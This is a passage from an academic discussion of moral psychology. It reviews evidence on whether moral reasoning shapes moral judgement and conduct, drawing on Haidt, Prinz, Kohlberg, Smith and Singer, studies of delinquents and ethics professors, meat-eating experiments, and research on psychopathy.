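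The third study poses a further difficulty for Royzman's side because the students gave their verdicts first. Those who felt that the act was wrong may then have concluded that it must do damage. An experiment can test the direction of influence by giving only some people a reason. One set of experiments used the risk of harm, a reason that still applies when people are told that nobody was hurt. We blame a drunk driver who gets home safely because he might have killed someone, and Julie and Mark also took a risk. The researchers changed the pair to cousins so that fewer people would give the most severe rating. Among 238 American adults, how likely harm seemed correlated with how wrong the act seemed at 0.64.

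In the last of these experiments, some people read about three ways the act could have gone badly, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group rated the cousins' act 5.04 on average and the second 4.57. For a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats part of a corpse, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, thinking about risk must have made the judgements more severe. The effect was small, though, and people who had not been reminded of any risk still disapproved on average. Reading about a family discovering the secret may have upset people as well as giving them a reason to disapprove.

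Some people may object to what a harmless but offensive act suggests about the person who did it. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when they had to justify a judgement about the person's character than when they had to justify condemning the act. People who couldn't justify condemning the act might have had a reason all along, but for their judgement of the person.

*Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, still cites dumbfounding as support for the view that at least some moral judgements involve no conscious reflection. That view is hard to deny, but the dumbfounding experiments don't support the stronger claim that people's reasons usually make no difference to their judgements.

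### Prinz and the disgust experiments

The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Haidt, arguing that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgement because a moral judgement consists of an emotional response. Saunders (2017), in *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*, explains how reasoning fits into this view. Clara may need to work out whether keeping an overpayment counts as stealing. Once she decides it does, she responds with an emotion, and that emotion is her judgement that Daniel acted wrongly.

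A crude version of the view that emotion produces moral judgement has obvious counterexamples. People feel disgust at mouldy bread and anger at faulty printers without making any moral judgement, and they can calmly judge that tax avoidance is wrong. Prinz explains both kinds of case by appealing to sentiments, which are lasting dispositions to feel several emotions. On his account, to think that stealing is wrong is to be disposed to feel guilty if you steal and angry if someone else does. Anger at a printer doesn't come with a disposition to feel guilty, and a calm critic of tax avoidance may still be disposed to feel both emotions. A rationalist can accept that most people have such dispositions but say that they have them because they believe stealing is wrong.

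Experiments that induced emotions unrelated to the act being judged seemed to show that emotion can cause moral judgement, not just result from it. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". These people judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Some even found fault with a student representative who had only tried to choose interesting topics for discussion. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a foul smell also made people's moral judgements more severe.

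Later research has undermined this evidence. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies, published and unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the control group only about 53% of the time. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared.

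Prinz worked on one of the original experiments, in which 57 people were given a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water. Those who had the bitter drink judged misdeeds more harshly. In 2020, a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found no reliable effect.

These failures remove the best experimental support for the claim that emotion is sufficient. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it is necessary, since Prinz can say that a bad smell has nothing to do with a person's lasting sentiments. Testing whether emotion is necessary requires people who lack the relevant emotions, and the best candidates are certain clinical patients. The experiments are also little help in understanding emotions that are a response to the act itself. Disgust at a politician who takes bribes may well influence how people judge him, even if disgust at a bitter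 drink does not.

### How empathy joins principles

Haidt and Prinz mostly discuss adults. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied how children's feelings for others develop, and described the process in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000). He defines empathy as a feeling that fits another person's situation better than one's own.

Hoffman traced empathy back to newborns' contagious crying. Towards the end of the first year, a child who sees someone hurt may seek comfort for herself, as though she were the one in pain. In the second year she tries to help but offers what would comfort her, so she may fetch her own mother for a crying friend although the friend's mother is in the room. From about two, children begin to realise that other people have feelings and needs of their own. Later in childhood they can consider someone's life as a whole, and feel for a classmate who laughs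 at a party but is seriously ill. Each change depends on what the child understands about other people, so thinking has a large role in Hoffman's account even in the development of empathy.

Empathy becomes guilt when children realise that they caused the other person's distress. Hoffman thought that parents help most by pointing this out, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying", which he called induction. If a parent only shouts or threatens, the child thinks about herself instead. After many episodes of induction, the child feels guilty at the thought of hurting someone, even when no parent is present.

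Hoffman knew that empathy is unreliable. People feel more for friends, for those who resemble them and for whoever is in front of them, and too much distress can make them turn away. Moral principles help to correct this. A teenager may learn the principle that everyone deserves a fair hearing while feeling sorry for somebody who didn't get one. She then associates some of that feeling with the principle, and can later apply it to a stranger she would otherwise have felt little for. In Hoffman's view, empathy leads her to care about the principle, which in turn makes her empathy steadier and fairer.

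This means that principles depend on empathy to motivate people, much as Hume would expect. John Gibbs disagrees, because he thinks cognition and empathy are both primary sources of moral motivation. A child who understands that pouring juice into a taller glass can't change the amount feels that the amount *must* be the same, and is bothered if someone insists otherwise. Gibbs believes unfairness bothers people in a similar way. When one child does all the work and another takes the reward, we want to put it right, and not only because we feel sorry for the first child.

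Gibbs discusses a white teenager in Atlanta whom the psychiatrist Robert Coles interviewed. The teenager at first joined in abusing a black student at his newly desegregated school, but over several weeks he noticed how politely the student behaved under constant insults. One day he stepped in to stop the others, and was surprised to hear himself apologise. He may have felt the student's pain, or seen that the student had done nothing to deserve the abuse. Gibbs thinks both motives mattered.

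If Gibbs is right, premise 2 of Hume's argument is false, since recognizing unfairness can motivate a person without sympathy. Hume's followers would call her discomfort at unfairness another calm passion, but she would have that passion only because she understands what fairness requires, which is close to what Kohlberg believed. In practice, someone who feels little sympathy for a disliked colleague may still refuse to cheat him because it would be unfair.

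### Reasoning behind quick judgements

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, Joshua May (2019) thinks that fast moral judgements often involve reasoning that people don't notice. He compares them with watching the start of a film in which two characters who share a home sit in separate rooms, looking exhausted and angry. The audience concludes that they are a couple who have just had a fight, usually without consciously going through the steps. Similarly, people automatically take account of how much harm an act caused, whether it was deliberate and whether the person acted or merely let something happen. May also cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies and over 24,000 participants, which found that people judge harm somewhat more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect.

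Haidt could agree with much of this, since he and May partly differ only in how they define "reasoning". But they also disagree about what emotions do. Suppose a video about refugees fills someone with compassion and she decides that her country should take them in. On May's account, the compassion drew her attention to suffering she had overlooked, much as surprise at a strange result can make a mathematician recheck a proof. In many other cases the emotion comes after the judgement. People who give up meat for moral reasons are more likely to find it disgusting, and people feel sorrier for a student who missed classes because of a car accident than for one who left town with friends.

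These examples show that emotion need not come first, though they don't show that it rarely does. May (2019) himself describes his optimism about moral reasoning as only of the "glass half full" sort in *Defending optimistic rationalism*, a reply to his critics.

Developmental psychologists, including Audun Dahl and Melanie Killen, add that a judgement can be quick now because the person reasoned about such cases earlier. An adult knows instantly that seven eights are fifty-six, but once had to work it out. In the same way, a child who has often argued about taking turns may later see at once that someone has pushed in. Fine makes a similar argument against Haidt in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, that past reasoning can become automatic. So we can't tell from the speed of an adult's judgement whether reasoning produced it. We would have to know how she acquired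 it, since a quick judgement may equally come from years of hearing what her parents disapproved of.

Dahl and Killen also hold that reasons can change judgements, and some direct evidence supports this. Killen and colleagues asked preschoolers which of two children should join a game, for example a boy or a girl who both wanted to play with dolls. Children who chose by stereotype and then heard an argument about fairness were more likely to change their minds than children who chose fairly and then heard an argument from stereotypes. If the children had only been trying to please the adult, both arguments should have worked about equally well.

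Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried something similar with adults, using the story of Julie and Mark. Some read a strong argument in the pair's defence, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children and so is no guide when contraception prevents pregnancy. Others read a weak one, that the act added to the love in the world. People who had to answer immediately were no more convinced by the strong argument than by the weak one, but those who had two minutes to think found the act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. Haidt's model allows for this through link 5, but he expected such cases to be rare when the first intuition is powerful, and few are more powerful than the one against incest. It is unclear how often people deliberate for that long outside a laboratory.

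### Causes and justification

Prinz concludes from his account that our moral convictions "lack a rational foundation". This is a claim about whether they are justified as well as what causes them. Clara might distrust a set of accounts because they make her uneasy. If her unease comes from years of experience with false invoices, her suspicion may be well founded even though she did no conscious reasoning. Huck reasoned his way to a bad belief, that he should hand Jim over. Haidt recognises this distinction. He says that his model describes how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to make them, and that following intuition can have disastrous results in public policy.

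According to May, to argue that a belief is unjustified because of its cause, one must show that a certain factor is the main basis of the belief and that this factor is morally irrelevant. He thinks sweeping arguments of this kind usually fail to show one or the other. A bad smell is irrelevant to whether fraud is wrong, but it hardly affects what people think of fraud. Disgust at a corrupt politician may affect what people think of him, but it is usually a response to his corruption, which is relevant. Narrower arguments can succeed. If someone objects to hurting dogs but not pigs, and the only explanation is that dogs are cute, she has a good reason to reconsider.

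Saunders distinguishes three ways in which reasoning might be necessary for moral judgement. First, it might cause every judgement, which the evidence for quick intuitions makes very unlikely. Second, people might need it to develop the capacity to judge at all. Saunders thinks they do, since even guilt requires an understanding of responsibility, but he points out that this does not justify what they learn. Third, people might need reasoning to keep their moral views in order, so that these make sense to themselves and to others. When his students notice that they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save five, many look for a relevant difference or change one of their answers.

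This last role is compatible with Haidt's account of where first judgements come from. Clara may condemn Daniel instantly and still use reasoning to check whether she would excuse the same thing in a friend. But Saunders admits that consistency is not enough. A racist could remove every contradiction from his views and hold them even more firmly, and we would still say his moral judgement was flawed. Saunders therefore adds that a person must also give weight to the right considerations, but he does not claim that the racist would identify them by reasoning alone.

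## Whether better moral reasoning leads to better conduct

Suppose Clara, the honest accountant, has always accepted expensive gifts from clients, and a colleague persuades her that they bias her work. Reasoning has changed her moral view, but she may still accept the gifts. Philosophers have asked what connects a moral judgement with the wish to act on it, and psychologists have compared how people reason with how they behave.

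### Smith on judgement and motivation

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith imagines that he thinks it right to vote for the libertarians and wants to do so, until someone convinces him that he should vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for the social democrats instead. Smith thinks any theory of moral judgement has to explain why a good person's motives follow her judgements so reliably.

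Motivational internalists, such as Smith, think a moral judgement itself motivates a person to act on it. Externalists think motivation also requires a separate desire. Smith argues that externalists can explain why a good person's motivation reliably follows her moral judgements only by assuming she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. She would then want to help her friends only because helping them is right. Smith calls this a fetish, since we expect good people to care about their friends directly.

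*Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* discusses one reply, James Dreier's suggestion that a good person has a desire about her own desires. Clara wants to be someone who cares about whatever is right. When she decides that the gifts are wrong, this desire leads her to start caring, for their own sake, about the people her biased work could mislead.

Externalists can also deny that wanting to do what is right is a fetish. In *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, Bosco (2025) challenges that charge. Arnon Keren points out that we are often unsure what morality requires. If Clara doesn't yet know whether the gifts are acceptable, a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, gives her a motive to find out and act on the answer. She can have this desire and still care about her clients directly. Smith's argument therefore doesn't rule out externalism.

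Smith's own explanation of the connection matters more for the sufficiency thesis. He thinks that to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Suppose Clara believes this about returning the gifts but has no wish to return them. Her desires conflict with her belief about what she would want if she were fully rational. Rational people tend to remove such conflicts, so she will acquire the wish. If Smith is right, reasoning can create a new motive.

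Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects the assumption behind this account, that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational. He also thinks Smith fails to show that people who aren't moved by their moral judgements are irrational. Smith later changed his mind about several things in the book but still believes the solution lies in some form of moral rationalism.

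The amoralist, who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them, is the usual counterexample to internalism. Smith compares him to someone blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. Some philosophers would say this person doesn't fully understand colour words, because he has never seen colour. Smith thinks the amoralist likewise uses "right" and "wrong" without fully understanding them. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because an amoralist may be able to apply moral words to new cases and explain his answers, and an externalist will say he understands them as well as anyone. Psychopaths may be real amoralists, although psychologists disagree about how well they understand morality.

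Weakness of will, such as the apathy and despair Michael Stocker lists, is less of a problem for Smith's claim, which makes an exception for people who are practically irrational. Depression can make people irrational in this sense. The exception makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because any unmotivated person might count as irrational.

Even if Smith is right, his argument supports only part of the sufficiency thesis. It concerns what happens after someone reaches a moral judgement, and doesn't show that reasoning will lead Daniel, the dishonest accountant, to the right one. Smith expects fully rational people to come to have the same desires about what to do, but Sharon Street's coherent Caligula would be an exception. Even someone who judges correctly may act against that judgement out of greed or fear, and how often this happens is a question for psychologists.

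### Moral stage and conduct

Kohlberg expected people at higher moral stages to behave better, though not always. With two colleagues, he wrote that "moral conduct is conduct governed by moral judgment". Lapsley and Narvaez, in *Moral Psychology at the Crossroads*, object that this definition leaves out a great deal of what a theory of morality should explain, because much of our thinking is automatic. If Clara returns a dropped wallet without stopping to think, it isn't clear that any judgement governed what she did. Most researchers have simply recorded whether people cheat, help or break the law.

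Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies of moral reasoning and conduct in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). Roughly three-quarters found some link between the two. Ten of the 15 studies of delinquents, for example, found that they reasoned at a lower stage than other adolescents. The evidence that people at higher stages are more honest and more generous was weaker. Blasi found little support for the claim that postconventional reasoners are better at resisting social pressure when they have to act, which is what we would most expect of people who judge by their own principles.

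#### A sit-in and an experiment on obedience

Kohlberg's favourite evidence came from a sit-in at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 1964, when students occupied a building because the university had restricted political activity on campus. Norma Haan and two colleagues later gave Kohlberg's dilemmas to students who had taken part and students who hadn't. *The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action* (Fraenkel, 1980) reports that, in the original results, about 80% of the students at Stage 6 had joined the sit-in, compared with half of those at Stage 5 and only about 10% of those at Stages 3 and 4. But 60% of the men at Stage 2 had also joined, so participation did not rise steadily with stage.

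Kohlberg and Daniel Candee rescored the answers with the later manual, reported the results in 1984, and returned to the data in *Moral judgment and moral action* (1987). On the new scoring, the students ranged from Stage 3 to a mixture of Stages 4 and 5, and the share who had joined the sit-in rose with stage. Students at higher stages were more likely to think it was right. Among those who did, students at higher stages were also more likely to have joined. Kohlberg and Candee concluded that people make two judgements before they act, first about what is right and then about whether it is up to them to do it. They thought people at higher stages were less inclined to excuse themselves from responsibility.

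The timing of the interviews weakens this conclusion. The students answered after the protest, so those who had risked arrest for a principle had a good reason to talk about principles. Thoughtful people also disagreed about the politics of the sit-in, so a Stage 5 student who opposed it and stayed at home would have acted on her judgement as faithfully as one who supported it and joined.

The other well-known case is Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which a scientist told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Kohlberg interviewed a small group of the participants. In his original analysis, about 75% of those at the highest stage had refused to continue, compared with 13% of the others. When he and Candee rescored the interviews, they again found people at higher stages were more likely to stop.

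They also noticed that some people below Stage 5 reached the same conclusions as postconventional reasoners but couldn't state the principles behind them. They found that these people, whom they called "Type B", were more likely to refuse the scientist's orders. Taking Type B into account makes moral judgement fit conduct better, but it makes stage less important, because a Type B person at Stage 3 may behave better than a more sophisticated reasoner. Huckleberry Finn is a more extreme example, since he does the right thing without even being able to endorse the right conclusion.

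#### Young offenders

Geert-Jan Stams and colleagues published a much larger test in 2006, combining 50 studies covering 4,814 young people. On average, delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgement than non-delinquents of the same age, a large difference by the standards of psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-delinquent would outscore a randomly chosen delinquent about 70% of the time, but about 22% of delinquents would outscore the average non-delinquent. Moral judgement accounts for about 13% of the variation between young people in whether they are delinquent.

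Some of the difference in moral reasoning may be a result of punishment rather than a cause of crime. The difference was 0.82 in studies of young people who were locked up and 0.52 in studies of those who weren't. It was largest, at 1.34, for those who had been locked up for 18 months or more. Institutions give young people few chances to make decisions or consider other people's points of view. Judges may also be more likely to lock up adolescents who defend themselves badly, or may give longer sentences to those who already reasoned poorly. Still, the difference of 0.52 outside institutions is too big to dismiss.

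The tests may also overestimate the reasoning that offenders use in daily life. Kohlberg and two colleagues found that prisoners reasoned at lower stages about problems in prison than about dilemmas like Heinz's. Better reasoning can also serve as an excuse. Petronio found in 1980 that young offenders who returned to court had higher moral judgement scores than those who did not, and suggested that the returning offenders appealed to supposedly higher standards to make their offences seem less bad.

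Studies of reoffending avoid one problem with these comparisons, because everyone in them has already broken the law. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders. The correlation between more mature moral thinking and not reoffending was 0.20, compared with 0.11 for moral emotions. If half of 200 offenders reoffended, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 40 of the 100 with more mature moral thinking reoffended, compared with 60 of the other 100, so predicting reoffending from maturity would be wrong for 80 of the 200.

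The correlation was 0.57 when offenders had to produce their own moral reasons, but only 0.16 when they chose from ready-made ones. This fits Stams and colleagues' finding that interviews distinguish delinquents from others better than questionnaires do. Someone who can recognise a good moral reason on paper may not think of it when he is tempted to steal.

#### Trying to improve conduct by improving reasoning

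If poor moral reasoning causes crime, improving it should reduce crime. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, combined studies of programmes designed to improve moral reasoning, mostly through group discussions and training in social skills. The programmes improved moral judgement by an average of 0.39 standard deviations across 11 studies, but their average effect across 11 studies of reoffending was 0.03, or practically nothing.

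This evidence that better reasoning makes no difference to conduct is weaker than it seems. Only two studies measured both moral judgement and reoffending, so the reoffending results mostly come from different young people than the ones whose reasoning improved. Five of the 11 studies of reoffending tested a family of programmes that had hardly improved moral judgement in the studies that measured it. The improvement in judgement is also uncertain, because the three randomised trials found an average effect of only 0.03.

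If the correlation of 0.20 between moral thinking and not reoffending is entirely causal, a rough estimate is that an improvement of 0.39 standard deviations in judgement should reduce reoffending by about 0.20 × 0.39, or 0.08 standard deviations. The reoffending studies could easily have missed an effect this small, because their margin of error ran from −0.14 to 0.20. With the higher correlation of 0.57, the expected effect would be about 0.22, just outside that range. The results therefore count against a powerful effect of moral reasoning on crime but are compatible with a modest one.

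### What else moral conduct requires

Kohlberg's sequence from logic to action has a single step between moral judgement and conduct. James Rest instead divided the process into four components, which *Between Moral Judgement and Action* describes as leading from the perception of a moral situation to moral action.

| Component | What Clara has to do | How she could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that the overpayment affects somebody | She treats it as a bookkeeping error |
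| Judging | Decide that she should return it | She thinks that careless clients deserve to lose money |
| Prioritising | Put honesty before what else she wants | She agrees that keeping it is wrong but wants a holiday more |
| Carrying through | Make the awkward phone call | She keeps putting it off until the year's accounts are closed |

Rest did not think people always go through these components in order. If Clara already wants the holiday, for example, she may avoid noticing that it would leave anyone worse off. Kohlberg's interview measures only the second component, since the interviewer describes the problem to people and then asks for a verdict that has no consequences for them.

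Experiments by other psychologists and economists illustrate the other three. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people divide money between themselves and a stranger. People were less generous when they could avoid finding out how their choice would affect the stranger, which suggests that we sometimes prefer not to notice. Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to choose whether they or someone else would get the more attractive of two tasks. Most thought tossing a coin was the fairest method, but those who said they had tossed one gave themselves the better task far more than half the time. They knew what fairness required and wanted to look fair, but they cared more about getting the better task.

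Richard Krebs and Kohlberg gave schoolchildren a chance to cheat on a test. About 15% of those who showed some principled reasoning cheated, compared with 55% at the conventional level and 70% at the preconventional level. Cheating at Stage 4 also varied with strength of will, which they estimated from how well a child could concentrate. At that stage, 26% of the strong-willed children cheated, compared with 74% of the weak-willed ones. Children can evidently believe in rules and still be unable to resist breaking them.

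#### Moral identity

Blasi suggested that conduct also depends on moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. If honesty is central to Clara's idea of herself, she would betray herself as well as her client by cheating. Christine Korsgaard similarly says that obligations come from our practical identities. Blasi's idea would explain how two people can reason equally well about fraud and only one commit it.

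Psychologists usually measure moral identity with a questionnaire in which people imagine someone who is caring, fair, honest and so on, then say how strongly they want to be like that. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour. The correlation was 0.25 when people reported their own behaviour and about 0.17 when researchers observed it. People who want to seem moral may exaggerate both their moral identity and their behaviour, though this doesn't appear to explain the whole correlation.

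Some had expected moral identity to predict conduct better than anything else. The table compares it with other predictors. The first correlation is converted from Stams and colleagues' result, and the last comes from Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer's 2013 analysis of children and adolescents.

| Predictor | Conduct | Correlation | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Delinquency | 0.36 | 87% |
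| Moral thinking | Not reoffending | 0.20 | 96% |
| Moral identity | Moral behaviour in general | 0.22 | 95% |
| Emotions people expect to feel after acting well or badly | Moral behaviour in general | 0.18 | 97% |

These figures are typical of social psychology, and some of the unexplained variation is measurement error. A small correlation can also matter over a lifetime of decisions. But nobody could use any of these measures to tell Clara from Daniel with much confidence. We also can't add the percentages, because the predictors overlap and the studies measured different kinds of conduct.

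Moral identity is also only a partial explanation, since it doesn't tell us why some people come to care about being moral. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues consider, in *Phronesis and the Knowledge–Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education*, whether Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom could bring the various influences together. A practically wise person notices what matters, has fitting emotions and can weigh conflicting considerations. This is an attractive description of a good person, but "practical wisdom" risks becoming a name for whatever makes people act well. Researchers would have to measure it separately from good conduct before they could use it to explain that conduct.

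*Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* argues that rational deliberation alone rarely produces moral action, and that almost all moral action has some influences that Kohlberg would have considered external to a person's reason. The evidence above supports this conclusion. It is consistent with the precondition thesis, which does not hold that reasoning is enough, but it counts against the view that good reasoning alone leads to good conduct.

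### Do ethics professors behave better?

Ethics professors spend their careers reasoning about right and wrong. If such reasoning improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel first looked at library books, and reported in a 2009 paper that fairly obscure ethics books, borrowed mainly by professors and advanced students, were about 50% more likely to be missing than similar books in other areas of philosophy. This gives no sign that ethicists are unusually honest, though it doesn't prove that they steal books, since anyone might have taken them.

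Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors at universities in five American states for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. The questions covered behavior such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and replying to students' emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust also looked for evidence beyond the professors' own answers, for example by checking voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students to see who would reply. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the other professors.

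The results were most striking for meat, where the groups differed much more in their moral views than in what they ate. Among ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists, 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

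In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on most questions, and on some questions they and other philosophers had more lenient views than their colleagues. But the German-speaking ethicists were more opposed to eating meat and said they ate less of it. So ethicists' opinions and conduct do sometimes go together, although this finding relies on the professors' own reports.

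Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. An ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong may notice that her colleagues, including other ethicists, still eat it. She then thinks less of everyone's behaviour, including her own, but sees no need to be better than the rest. Alternatively, ethicists may be good at finding excuses. Or perhaps some people study ethics because they find it hard to behave well, in which case their studies may have improved them without making them better than average.

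These surveys are not enough to choose between such explanations, because they don't show how the same people would have behaved without studying ethics. They also compare only professors, who are all highly educated, so the results concern the effect of extra expertise in ethics, not whether people who reason fairly well behave better than people who reason badly. But if moral reasoning had a powerful effect on conduct, ethics professors who have practised it for decades should behave visibly better than other professors.

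### Teaching students about meat

An experiment gives better evidence of causation because researchers decide who hears an argument. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article and attended a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a related video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

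The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The meat group's share fell by about one-seventh after a few hours of study at most. The students had no obvious reason to try to impress the researchers when they bought lunch.

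It wasn't clear whether the argument or the video had caused the change. In a second study, the same researchers gave 730 students an article by James Rachels that argues for vegetarianism, followed by a discussion. Half of the students also saw a film with footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no difference. Among students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, but it stayed constant among students who hadn't taken the classes.

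The film may have strengthened the effect on purchases, but only 113 of the students in the classes had usable receipts, too few to be sure. We also can't tell whether students were following the argument or were impressed that their teachers took it seriously. A control group that discussed the same topic with a weak argument would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also counted only food bought on campus, and some students may have eaten burgers elsewhere.

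Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The students then bought meat about five percentage points less often than a control group, and the difference persisted for three years. The talk appealed partly to self-interest, so the change is less clearly an effect of *moral* reasoning.

These experiments are good evidence that moral arguments can affect what people do. They may also explain why the professors looked ordinary. Most of the students kept buying meat, and the effect of one class would be hard to see in a survey of a few hundred people who differ in age, income and upbringing. The students' choice was also unusually easy to change, because they could replace a burger with something that costs about the same. Nobody has shown that a 50-minute discussion would persuade Daniel to give back several thousand pounds.

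### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer, who later helped run the meat experiments, argues that reasoning is like an escalator that takes us further than we intended. He illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who opened a geometry book and found a theorem he thought impossible. Hobbes followed the proof back through the earlier theorems until he had to accept it.

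Singer thinks something similar happens in ethics. Early humans lived in groups and had to justify their behaviour to one another. "Because I want it" would not persuade anyone else, so they had to give reasons the rest of the group could accept. This forced them to treat their own interests as no more important, in themselves, than those of other members. Then someone could ask why outsiders' interests should count for less. An answer that appealed only to group membership would look as arbitrary as "because I want it". As people keep asking this question, they gradually extend their concern to all human beings and, Singer argues, to animals.

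He does not claim that everyone will reason their way to impartiality, since people have desires that conflict with it and can refuse to think any further. But he believes that inconsistency makes us uncomfortable. He cites Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, which described the tension between white Americans' belief in equality and their treatment of black Americans. Such a tension can last for generations, but reformers can appeal to it.

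The results on meat fit the first part of Singer's claim fairly well. Students who considered an argument about animals became more likely to accept its conclusion. American ethicists, who have presumably considered such arguments most often, were the most critical of eating meat. But the students read articles their teachers had chosen, so the experiments don't show that people reasoning on their own would reach impartial conclusions. People who already care about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists. German-speaking ethicists had more lenient views on some questions, which suggests that further reasoning doesn't always make people more demanding.

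The evidence that better moral reasoning improves conduct is weaker. Among the American ethicists, a large difference in opinion went with little difference in diet. Reasoning seems to change many people's opinions without changing their habits. Singer could reply that his image of reason as an escalator describes centuries of history, and that small changes in each generation can add up, especially once laws and customs change so that good conduct no longer depends on individual effort. An experiment lasting a few weeks can't test this. It is also hard to test against history, because trade, migration and political struggle also brought people into contact with strangers whose interests they had ignored.

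Even if the historical claim is correct, it may not apply to Daniel. Singer's process starts when people have to justify themselves to others. Daniel has hidden the fraud so well that nobody will ask him to justify it, and he can use his skill in reasoning to keep it hidden.

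## Psychopathy, brain injury and autism as tests

Daniel, the accountant who hides his fraud, is imaginary, so he can't show that real people ever combine good reasoning with indifference to others. Philosophers who want a real example usually choose psychopaths. Patients with certain brain injuries and autistic people are also useful test cases, because they seem to be impaired in some abilities but not in others that usually develop alongside them.

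### The argument from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a habit of manipulating others. It seems to refute the sufficiency thesis.

1. Psychopaths reason normally.
2. Psychopaths lack moral concern.
3. So normal reasoning is not enough to give a person moral concern.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are ambiguous. "Reason normally" might refer to intelligence, instrumental rationality or responsiveness to reasons. "Lack moral concern" might mean that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, or that they can but don't care.

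Premise 2 is also partly true by definition. Researchers usually identify psychopaths with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which a trained assessor scores 20 items from 0 to 2, using an interview and the person's records. Some items, such as callousness and lack of remorse, are themselves failures of moral concern. The usual threshold is 30 points out of 40, but only four items cover emotional deficits, so someone could score zero on all four and still reach 32. A group of "psychopaths" may include some people who feel a good deal of remorse.

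### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

In 1995 James Blair gave Turiel's questions about moral and conventional rules to 20 offenders in British secure hospitals, ten of them psychopaths. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the psychopaths tended to say none of the acts would be acceptable, even if an authority allowed them. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat hitting someone much as other people treat talking in class, as something an authority could permit. The other offenders distinguished the two kinds of rule. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

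The psychopaths were men who hoped to be released, so they had an obvious reason to condemn everything, and Blair himself suggested that they were trying to show they had learned the rules. Many philosophers nevertheless concluded that psychopaths do not understand what makes moral rules special.

*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), by Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl, removed this incentive. They asked 109 prisoners to sort the acts and told them how many belonged in each category, so nobody could look good by calling them all moral wrongs. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts, but intelligence and some groups of psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

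A prisoner could pass this test just by knowing what other people think, as an atheist can list the acts that the Catholic Church considers sins. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment with American online workers that separates knowing society's standards from personally holding them. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's understanding of society's standards, those traits should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that differences in understanding and differences in personal standards both matter. However, the participants were members of the general public, and few would have met the checklist's threshold.

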